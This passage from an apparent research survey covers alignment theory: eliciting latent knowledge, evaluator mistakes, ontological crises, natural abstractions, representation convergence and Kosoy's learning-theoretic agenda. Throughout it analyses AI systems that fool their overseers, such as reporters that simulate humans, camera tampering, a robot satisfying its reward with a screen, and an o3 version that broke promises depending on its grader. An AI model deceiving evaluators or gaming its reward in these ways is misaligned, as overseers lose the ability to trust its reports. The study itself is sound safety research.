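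A robot with the wrong hypothesis might try to get its situation recorded and labelled, whether or not the river had a bridge. A poorer model that did not include the labellers could not have represented this hypothesis. The improvement in the model that lets the classifier reject new tricks therefore also lets it mistake the goal in a new way.

Demski's remedy is to have people judge the hypotheses themselves. In one version, they classify invented cases, including worlds where a bridge stands but no people exist to evaluate it. A person who calls this a bridge contradicts the hypothesis about labels, because the label comes from outside the invented world.

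The drawback is that the system has to explain the states of its learned model in terms people can understand, which Demski calls a Pandora's box of its own. People can also misjudge a case from its description. This leaves open the hypothesis that a positive case is anything a person would call a bridge after seeing the description.

### Asking the model what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem with the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show. A search then selects actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor gets the resulting footage right, it presumably represents the tampering somewhere. The designers therefore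 train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state.

They can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer, such as simple plans made by a weak AI. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether that position is inside the vault.
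- A human simulator looks only at the footage and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

The two disagree when a plan is too sophisticated for people to follow. The human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe whenever it looks safe, so the search favours tampering as much as before. If the labellers make even one mistake in training, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

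Better labels don't fully solve the problem. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage truthfully. AI assistants could teach that person more about cameras and computers. Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter could then simulate a better-informed person, and would fail only when the AI exploited something that even this person didn't understand, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory.

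A stronger predictor may cause a penalty on complexity to favor the reporter that simulates a person over the one that translates. The translator needs a rule that connects the predictor's variables to human concepts, and this rule may become more complex as the predictor grows. The human simulator needs a model of the person's reasoning, whose size doesn't depend on the predictor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the simulator takes 10 million bits, while the translator takes 2 million for a small predictor and 40 million for a large one. The penalty would then select the translator for the small predictor and the simulator for the large one.

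A penalty on computing time might favour the translator. The predictor has already computed what is happening in the vault, and a translator can reuse that work, while a human simulator has to infer an answer from the footage. This advantage could grow with the predictor, but it disappears if the training questions are too easy, since simulating a person may then take less computing time than searching a very large model. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a set of questions hard enough to favour the translator, and leave this for further research.

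They also consider penalising a reporter that uses the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. But the predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has predicted the tampering, a reporter can tell without the footage that people will think the diamond is safe, even though the predictor hasn't yet worked out whether the robber takes it.

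Another proposal would reward a reporter for answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* objects that the reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person might infer from the footage. Its answers would then vary without revealing what the predictor knew.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, even if that case is unlikely. The arguments show that no known method is guaranteed to produce the translator, but they don't show that ordinary training usually produces the human simulator.

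### What training on answers can guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn part of this argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. They call an agent robustly capable if it chooses the best policy for its training objective under every change in the environment's probabilities. Their version of the human simulator is the evaluation simulator, which answers with whatever the evaluator believes.

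The first theorem on evaluators covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. Suppose the inspector always mistakes painted plywood for steel, and the agent earns a point when its answer matches his judgement. On a plywood bridge, an honest "no" earns nothing and a false "yes" earns a point. A robustly capable agent therefore has to answer "yes", and by the theorem every such agent is the evaluation simulator. Better learning is harmful in this case because it enables the agent to predict the evaluator's errors. An agent too weak to notice the inspector's habit might have stayed honest.

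The other theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training cases, it may produce the evaluation simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and it doesn't cover methods that inspect the agent's internal workings and use what they find to favour honest agents. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the translation problem that makes large predictors difficult. So the difficulty in their theorems would remain even if the robot's model had a variable named "bridge".

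*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to train a language model with evaluators of varying quality and tell it which standard applies. Developers would then ask the model to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator, which nobody could provide in training, so the model would have to extrapolate from weaker evaluators. It could extrapolate to the truth, or to the judgement of a very careful person who still misses what people can't see. Training on the answers alone doesn't determine which the model learns.

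### When feedback fixes the objective

An evaluator's mistakes do less harm if the designers know what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only hovering in front of the ball. Designers who know that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp can treat the reward as evidence that people value grasping, and stop rewarding the hand for hovering.

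To make this exact, Lang and Forré describe each course of events $\xi$ by a list $\lambda(\xi)$ of the features it really has. A second list, $\epsilon(o)$, gives the features that the evaluator believes are present after seeing an observation $o$. The evaluator attaches a value to each feature, and the list $R$ contains these values. The true worth of a course of events and the evaluator's score are then

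$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle \qquad\qquad G_O(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R\rangle,$$

where the brackets mean that one multiplies each feature's strength by its value and adds up the results. The designers know $\lambda$, $\epsilon$ and the scores, and want to find $G$.

The feedback can't determine the objective if some change to $R$ alters the true worth of a course of events but leaves all the scores the same. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if every possible $\lambda(\xi)$ is a weighted sum of the beliefs $\epsilon(o)$ that the evaluator formed. When the designers know nothing in advance about $R$, this condition is also necessary.

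One of their examples concerns computer code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator sees four pieces of code and forms these beliefs, with one row for each piece and one column for each feature:

| Piece of code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
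| Third | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last piece contains a vulnerability that the evaluator missed. The vulnerability column is therefore all zeros, and a learner can't infer from the scores how the evaluator values vulnerabilities. It could fit the feedback perfectly even with an objective that rewards them.

The problem disappears if the evaluator also sees valid code and notices its vulnerability, which adds the row (1, 0, 0, 1). In an invented example, the evaluator gives this code −4 and gives 1 to the code with the missed vulnerability. Validity is then worth 1 and a vulnerability −5, so the designers can correct the evaluator's mistake by changing the score of 1 to 1 − 5 = −4. More labels couldn't separate Demski's two hypotheses, but one more piece of feedback is enough here because the designers know what the evaluator believed in each case.

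Prior knowledge about $R$ can replace some of the feedback. In another example, a child scores stories for their rule-breaking, non-linear telling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores for three stories are enough to determine the value she places on each of the four features if the designers already know that her value for scariness is the exact opposite of her value for moral lessons.

The hard part is knowing $\epsilon$, which describes how an evaluator's beliefs lead to a score. It is therefore one of the assumptions about people's mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a richer model can replace the exact one, provided that it can represent every combination of true worth and feedback that the exact model can, and that the feedback leaves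 no ambiguity in the richer model.

Lang and Forré suggest building the richer model from the internal states of a large neural network. The network would process the full course of events to give the true features. A second version would process only what the evaluator saw, perhaps with an instruction to think like a typical human evaluator, to give the believed features. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a network that imitates a person's answers may not imitate the person's beliefs internally.

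A stronger network helps because it has to detect the vulnerabilities that the evaluator misses, but it may also need more feedback. Four features required four suitable pieces of code. If a network's internal states varied independently in 10,000 directions, it would require at least 10,000 pieces, unless the designers knew something in advance about $R$. The proposal also needs a linear map from the network's internal states to the features in the evaluator's mind, which Lang and Forré assume exists for a sufficiently capable network. For that assumption to hold, better predictors would have to learn the features that people care about.

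## Do better predictors learn the concepts people care about?

A model that predicts better often replaces the objects in the old model instead of adding to them. Suppose the bridge robot starts with a model in which a solid slab crosses the river, and later finds that a model made of girders and welds predicts more accurately. If its goal was to keep the slab whole, somebody has to decide what that goal means in a model with no slab. Better prediction might bring the robot closer to its designers' concepts, since they care about cracked girders, but further improvements might replace those concepts with ones that nobody recognises.

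### When the model that defined the goal is replaced

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) named this situation an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. While the agent uses a classical model of physics, its designers can define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, the definition no longer refers to anything in the model.

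Better learning creates this crisis only for an agent with a world-level objective. The set of possible observations stays the same when the model improves, so AIXI can learn any physics without reinterpreting its reward. De Blanc still prefers world-level objectives, because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world.

He proposes translating the goal into the new model. Let $U$ be a utility function on the states of the old model, $O_0$, and suppose the agent now believes the new model, $O_1$. A function $\phi$ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The new state's utility is the average of $U$ under that distribution, so the problem reduces to choosing $\phi$.

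For this, de Blanc adds a function $\phi^{-1}$ in the opposite direction, which needn't be a true inverse, and adjusts both until each model can stand in for the other. One should be able to predict an action's result in the new model by translating the present state into the old model, applying the action there and translating back. The two models should also predict the same observations. In matrix form, $T^x$ gives the change of state after an action $x$, and $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The functions should make this sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences as small as possible:

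$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search from random starting points found several solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

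| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

The right end is an easy case because the agent can see when it is there. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Whether that is right depends on what the designer wanted, because "one step from the left end" and "a third of the way along" were the same place in the old corridor but are different places in the new one. The map uses only the two models' structure and predictions, so it can't determine which one the designer meant.

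De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models that have a finite number of states and share the same actions and sensors, and it takes too much computation for large models.

### Values that depend on human models

De Blanc's designers wrote the old model and knew what its states meant, but with human values the old model is in people's heads. John Wentworth described the resulting difficulty in a 2020 forum post, *The Pointers Problem*. People value things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their models of the world, not raw sense data. They care about the true values of these variables, regardless of what they believe those values to be. For example, someone may want a person who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out.

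Some latent variables in human models match nothing in the world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who sincerely wants ghosts to be happy. If the AI uses the person's model, it can interpret the goal but will predict badly. If it uses a better model, which contains no ghosts, the goal may be undefined. Progress in learning makes this choice harder because the AI's model becomes less like the person's.

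Asking people to judge the results does not avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world lower when the pictures include mass graves in the news, but they don't notice a massacre that the pictures don't show, so the AI may learn that they prefer massacres to go unreported. If the AI asked them to rank its actions instead, they would have to predict what the actions lead to, and some actions may have no place in their models of the world, just as genetic engineering had no place in a premodern thinker's model.

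Even so, Wentworth thinks that at least some latent variables correspond to structures in the world. An alien with a radically different model could still notice the pattern that people call a tree, because examining one tree gives information about others. On this account, a better predictor would still have the concept of a tree, even if it no longer had the concept of a ghost.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

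Wentworth generalised this thought into the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he split into three claims in 2021. The first is that in most physical systems, only a small summary of what happens in one place matters far away. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries. If all three hold, better prediction brings a machine's concepts closer to ours.

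Wentworth has also said that this is where he differs most from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers in AI alignment. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the hypothesis and expects advanced AI to use concepts alien to people, at least where it matters. If Wentworth agreed, he would find Yudkowsky's extreme pessimism reasonable.

As evidence that concepts converge, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear it. But this kind of evidence doesn't guarantee convergence, because two models can make the same predictions using quite different latent variables. The paper examines when convergence can be guaranteed.

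They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who give the same probability to every combination of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. These might be the detailed states of two separate portions of gas in one container. Each learner explains the observables with a latent variable $\Lambda$, and two conditions matter:

- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, neither observable gives any further information about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
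- Redundancy: either observable alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes very close. Anyone can estimate it precisely from either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of the two portions are nearly independent.

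The translation theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy.

Mediation means that everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common passes through Bob's variable. If each observable alone determines Alice's variable, then the observables have its value in common, so Bob's variable determines it too. For the converse, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally use $X_2$, so Alice's variable must also be a function of $X_2$ and therefore satisfies redundancy.

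This partly solves the problem for de Blanc's agent. A new physics may contain no atoms, but if it predicts the same measurements and fully explains how the portions of gas are related, its variables determine the temperature, at least approximately. The agent's old goal then has a meaning in the new model.

### What the theorem leaves out

Natural latents don't always exist. Two observables have an exact one only if they are independent given some quantity that each of them determines. For example, two cameras on opposite banks of a river both show whether a bridge stands, but the weather also affects both views, so the bridge alone doesn't satisfy mediation. The first half of the proof still applies, because it requires only redundancy of Alice's variable. Any model that fully explains how the two views are related must therefore determine whether the bridge stands. A crack that only one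 camera can see fails redundancy, so there is no guarantee that the model will determine whether the crack exists. A designer might get round this by choosing other observables, such as measurements of the bridge's vibration on two days, if both revealed the crack.

The approximate version of the theorem also needs care. Wentworth and Lorell work through a case in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records the median (in effect, the side that came up more often), then repeats the process. The two batches are independent given the bias. The second batch nearly always reveals the median of the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits.

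An error of 0.12 bits sounds small, but bits don't measure importance. If a girder has a 1.6 per cent chance of being cracked, there are only about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether it is cracked. "The girder is cracked" therefore counts as redundant within a tolerance of 0.12 bits, even when neither observable carries any information about cracks. Bob's variable could then omit the crack entirely without violating the theorem. For rare disasters, the tolerance has to be far smaller than the uncertainty about whether the disaster has happened.

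The theorem also assumes that the learners agree exactly on the observables and on how to divide them up. It shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide one, and Wentworth and Lorell say the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem doesn't cover what people value, either. Temperature is a natural latent, but nobody has shown that fairness or a good life is one.

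Finally, the theorem concerns variables in probabilistic models, not the contents of a trained network. Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal reason to expect networks to represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that must make its predictions from a limited amount of information will tend to use it.

### Similar predictions from dissimilar networks

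*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, its internal representation. These models give each output $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$, where $g(y)$ is a list of numbers for that output. Many language models have this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their lists vary in enough directions, a linear map turns one model's representations into the other's.

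The result doesn't hold when the probabilities are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose predictions become as close as one likes while no linear map connects their representations. They swap the positions of whole clusters of inputs, move the matching output vectors with them, and then lengthen the output vectors until both models are almost certain of the same answers. Similarly, some classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, performed about equally well with substantially different representations. In experiments on artificial data, however, wider networks had more similar representations.

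This doesn't contradict the theorem on natural latents, since a complicated function may still map one network to the other even when no linear function does. But Lang and Forré's proposal for correcting an evaluator's mistakes needs a linear map from the network to the features in the evaluator's mind, which good prediction alone doesn't guarantee.

### Do stronger models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from text and others from images. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The two sets overlapped more when the language model was stronger.

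*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. Two other studies from 2026 repeated the original experiment and found the same trend, but concluded that it supports a narrower claim.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can look more alike by chance. Wider networks get higher similarity scores even for unrelated data, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, measured how much similarity remained, and counted only the similarity above that level. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a common measure of overall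 similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for overlap between nearest neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances.

That agreement may be coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have another car as its neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. In a larger set, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set to 15 million items. The average overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 5.8 to 0.1 per cent. Pairs of models that both used text, or both used images, kept an overlap between 35 and 62 per cent. Agreement between text and images also remained stable if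 the neighbourhood grew with the set to always hold 1 per cent of the items.

Koepke and colleagues then tested the trend on 55 language models. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' similarity to a vision model had levelled off, and the original study's trend line predicted that similarity less accurately than a simple average would have. On two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

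Researchers also disagree about whether only local structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares the shortest network of links that joins all the items in each model. Agreement on the links generally grows with model capacity, even after the correction for chance, so convergence extends beyond small neighbourhoods. The convergence weakens when the links must also match in length.

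Agreement between language models is also weaker for fine distinctions than for coarse ones. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models by correlating their distances between sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods. But agreement was as high among sentences that shared a meaning as among sentences in general, so the models don't lose every fine distinction.

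A designer who wants a bridge needs coarse agreement to distinguish bridges from ferries, and fine agreement to distinguish a sound bridge from one with a cracked girder. Fine agreement matters because an agent that searches hard for easy ways to satisfy its goal will consider options like the cracked bridge. The low scores don't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, because they compare whole arrangements of inputs, and two models could arrange everything differently while each still contains a variable for cracks. But the scores do weaken one piece of evidence for the hypothesis, the 2024 study that Wentworth and Lorell cite.

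Models can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. The models also converged most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds against inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and favors the more modest claim that models may share a statistical account of whatever produces their data. Because people wrote the texts and took most of the photographs used in training, two models that learn the concept of a bridge may have got it from the world or from the people who described and photographed it.

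### Stating the goal in words

Training a language model to predict human writing rewards it for learning human concepts, so it may not matter whether every mind would learn those concepts from the world. If a model does learn them, designers can perhaps state a goal in ordinary words.

Matthew Barnett made this argument in a 2023 essay on value misspecification. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, had long stressed how hard it would be to write down what people value in a form a machine could use. Barnett replied that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes described to it about as sensibly as most people. He argued that its judgements come close to the function that had seemed so hard to write down. For the bridge, the robot's world model would predict where each plan leads, a program would describe the result in words, and a language model would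 judge whether the bridge was sound and had been built without injuries.

Measurements partly support this argument. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) finds that larger models come closer to people's ratings of what words mean. Scale helps less with emotion, agency, social inference and the causes of events, and human values depend heavily on all of these. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compares how people and models judge sentences, including sarcasm and slang. The models' judgements matched people's fairly well, but the relationships between those judgements matched much less well, so a model can give the usual answers without organising the cases as people do.

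One reply to Barnett is that a model may contain a concept without anyone knowing which variable represents it. This is again the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. On Barnett's argument, nobody needs to find the variable, because the word "sound" selects the concept, just as it does when two engineers talk without being able to inspect each other's brains.

Wentworth doubts that words can do this if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. An AI told to run a company in a way that people would accept would still interpret "company" and "accept" through its own concepts, which might match ours only in familiar cases. An extreme example from discussion of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is a system that models everything as quantum fields and learns to predict a philosopher's written judgements. Its predictions might follow the philosopher's beliefs or the state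 of the computer memory that holds the text. The two agree during training but can differ once there is no philosopher to predict.

Defenders of the language-model argument answer that such a system should be good at extracting human opinions from quantum fields, since it would have spent its whole training doing so, and that a person could remain present to correct it. That practice makes it likely that the system can represent the philosopher's beliefs, but it doesn't show that the system's objective refers to them. A person can also correct only the mistakes they notice. The natural abstraction hypothesis would help if it implied that the beliefs are a simpler target for learning than the contents of a memory chip.

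Yudkowsky himself replied to Barnett that understanding a goal is not the same as pursuing it. He said he had always expected a superintelligence to know what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. The robot behind its screen is an example, since it knows that the river is empty. Barnett's claim was narrower. He argued that developers now have something close to a usable statement of the goal, but left open whether training would produce an agent that pursues it. A usable statement would help a great deal in a system like AIXI, which has a separate slot for the utility function. A trained network has no such slot, and training can tie its behaviour to something other than the goal, as shown by the version of o3 that broke its promises depending on what it believed about its grader.

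The remaining reply is that a planner would search out the rare plans that a language model wrongly approves when acting as judge, just as it would with the bridge classifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan in 10,000 is harmful but scores higher than any good plan. A planner that considers 100 independent plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding and choosing such a plan. With 10,000 plans, the chance is 63 per cent.

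One answer is that the judge improves too. If the judge and the world model learn in the same way, they may generalise about equally well, and a planner that strays too far from familiar cases might only produce confused behaviour. The claim about confusion is doubtful, because an agent can maximise a faulty function consistently. Whether the judge keeps up depends on how quickly it improves relative to the planner. Suppose better learning cuts the judge's errors from one plan in 10,000 to one in 100,000, while better planning raises the number of plans considered from 100 to 10,000. The chance of choosing a harmful plan then rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent, even though the judge is ten times more reliable. If the designers had kept the search at 100 plans, the same improvement in the judge would have cut the chance to 0.1 per cent.

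## What follows for alignment research built on learning theory?

The danger from a planner that improves faster than its judge depends on how quickly each learns. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that tries to prove how fast learners improve. Its typical result is a regret bound, an upper limit on an agent's regret.

Regret is measured by whatever objective the theorem assumes. The bridge robot that scores its camera frames gets 0.29 more from using the screen than from building honestly, so honest building has a regret of 0.29 per bridge. Proving that this robot's regret will fall below 0.29 per bridge therefore proves that it will use the screen at least some of the time. The same bound would be reassuring for a robot that values the bridge itself.

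Vanessa Kosoy's research programme tries to supply both the bounds and a theory of what the objectives can refer to. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares the programme's aim to that of cryptography, where a proof shows that a system is secure if certain assumptions hold. People still have to check those assumptions. For example, a proof that assumes passwords are hard to guess doesn't protect a user whose password is their birthday.

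### Learning and value as separate problems

The programme starts from AIXI and lists five problems with it as a model of an ideal agent.

| Problem | What AIXI lacks | Main line of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited computing power | Hypotheses rich enough for the real world but simple enough to plan with | Compact languages for describing structured worlds |
| 2. Guarantees for particular environments | Bounds that cope with irreversible mistakes, password games and non-realizability | Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning |
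| 3. Value ontology | Utility functions over things the agent doesn't observe | Hidden rewards |
| 4. Cartesian privilege | Hypotheses that give the agent no special place in the universe | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
| 5. Descriptive agent theory | A way to tell which systems are agents and what they want | A measure of agency |

Non-realizability falls under problem 2, while value ontology is a separate problem, so Kosoy doesn't expect an agent to acquire a world-level objective just by learning better.

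Problem 2 arises because AIXI does well on average over all computable worlds, while people live in only one. A guarantee for that one world is hard to get even when the agent's hypotheses include it. If one action leads permanently to a good state and another to a bad one, an agent that doesn't know which is which can't safely find out by trying them. Passwords are also an obstacle, because an agent that has to guess a random password of 41 binary digits needs about a trillion attempts on average, even though the password adds only 41 bits to the description of the world. A bound on regret therefore can't grow slowly with the amount of information to be learned unless it treats such passwords separately.

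In an interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy presents infra-Bayesianism as her answer to non-realizability. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines the expected value of a function $f$ under such a set $\Psi$ as the worst one in the set:

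$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f] := \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]$$

In an invented example, the robot knows only that the chance of a flood is between 0.1 and 0.4. A quick bridge succeeds with probability 0.9 without a flood and fails with one. A bridge on deep piles succeeds with probability 0.6 either way. The quick bridge's worst-case probability of success is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, which is below 0.6, so the robot chooses the piles. A Bayesian robot that put the chance of a flood at 0.25 would give the quick bridge a 0.675 probability of success and choose it.

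This caution doesn't have to last. Suppose the robot also considers the hypothesis that the chance of a flood is between 0.1 and 0.2, under which the worst case for the quick bridge is 0.72. If this narrower hypothesis is true, an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis will earn about 0.72 or more on average, even without a complete description of the river, because it has to do nearly as well as the worst case under the most optimistic true hypothesis.

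Progress on these guarantees has been steady but partial. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved regret bounds for bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options and its choices don't change the state of the world. In one special case, the general theorem gives a bound that grows with $D^2\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of rounds and $D$ measures the problem's size. This is weaker than the $D\sqrt{N}$ bound from earlier work. The paper left open the extension to full reinforcement learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* then gave a more general theory, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with conventional ones.

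The 2025 framework also shows why value ontology needs separate treatment. It assumes a known reward function $r(a, o)$ of the agent's action and observation. A robot could therefore meet the framework's guarantee even if its hypotheses never contained the true river, and it could still put up the screen if $r$ gave the resulting frames a high score.

### Why translating the goal isn't enough

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls translating a world-level objective $U$ into $u(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid h]$ the obvious workaround but gives three reasons why it doesn't solve the problem.

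To prove that an agent can learn and plan in a reasonable time, theorists need to assume something about the utility function. Such assumptions may be natural for $U$ but not for $u$. For example, whether a bridge is sound might depend on the present state of a few dozen joints, while the translated score $u$ depends on everything the robot has seen that bears on those joints, combined by Bayes' rule. Kosoy warned in 2019 that a generic learning algorithm might need much more computation after the translation, because it couldn't exploit the special form of the resulting reward.

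Another reason is that a guarantee about $u$ doesn't imply one about $U$, as Kosoy's example with a single blank observation showed. The last is that the translated objectives of agents with different sensors have no common domain.

The translation preserves expected utility, so these objections don't imply that an agent with the translated objective would behave badly. They matter to someone who wants to prove that the agent will learn what it needs to know, or to define what it means for a machine and a person to want the same thing. A designer content with good average performance under the prior could ignore the first two objections.

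### Goals that an experiment can measure

Kosoy's instrumental reward functions restrict $U$ so that learning can help, by assigning rewards to instrumental states. An instrumental state describes how the world would respond to the agent from now on, giving the probability of each string of observations under every policy. Two situations are the same instrumental state if they would respond in the same way to anything the agent might try, even if a model labels them differently. An empty river behind a screen and a real bridge may look identical in the current frame, but they are different instrumental states if the robot can take the screen down and look.

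The reward $R$ must be continuous, which prevents it from depending heavily on what happens arbitrarily far in the future. It must also be affine, which means that for any two instrumental states $\mu$ and $\nu$ and any probability $p$,

$$R(p\mu + (1-p)\nu) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu).$$

For example, suppose a robot can test a weld by bending it or by pulling it, and either test destroys the weld. Half of supplier A's welds would pass both tests, and half would pass neither. Half of supplier B's welds would pass only the bending test, and half would pass only the pulling test. Whichever test the robot chooses, half of each supplier's welds pass, so a random weld from A is in the same instrumental state as a random weld from B. A reward for welds that would pass both tests would have to be 0.5 for A and 0 for B. No function of the instrumental state can assign both values, and the affine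 condition rules such a reward out.

An allowed reward is the average of a weld's chances of passing the two tests. The robot can estimate it by tossing a coin to choose the test and scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Kosoy's Theorem 1 generalises this. Let $\pi$ be an experiment, meaning a policy that is certain to stop eventually, and let $r(h)$ be a bounded score for the resulting history. Then

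$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu^{\pi}}[r(h)]$$

is an instrumental reward function, where $\mu^\pi$ is the distribution over histories when the agent runs the experiment from state $\mu$. Conversely, for every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment that estimates it without bias, using scores between −2 and 2. "Without bias" means that the scores are right on average, though any single score may be far off.

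The estimate applies to the state in which the experiment began, and the experiment may ruin that state. Kosoy imagines a paperclip-making agent with a closed box full of scrap metal. Outside levers control machinery that can shape the metal. Opening a shutter lets the agent see inside but makes the machinery thrash and spoil the result. The agent can open the shutter now and then to learn what the levers do, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to make paperclips, so it hardly ever sees what it is working for.

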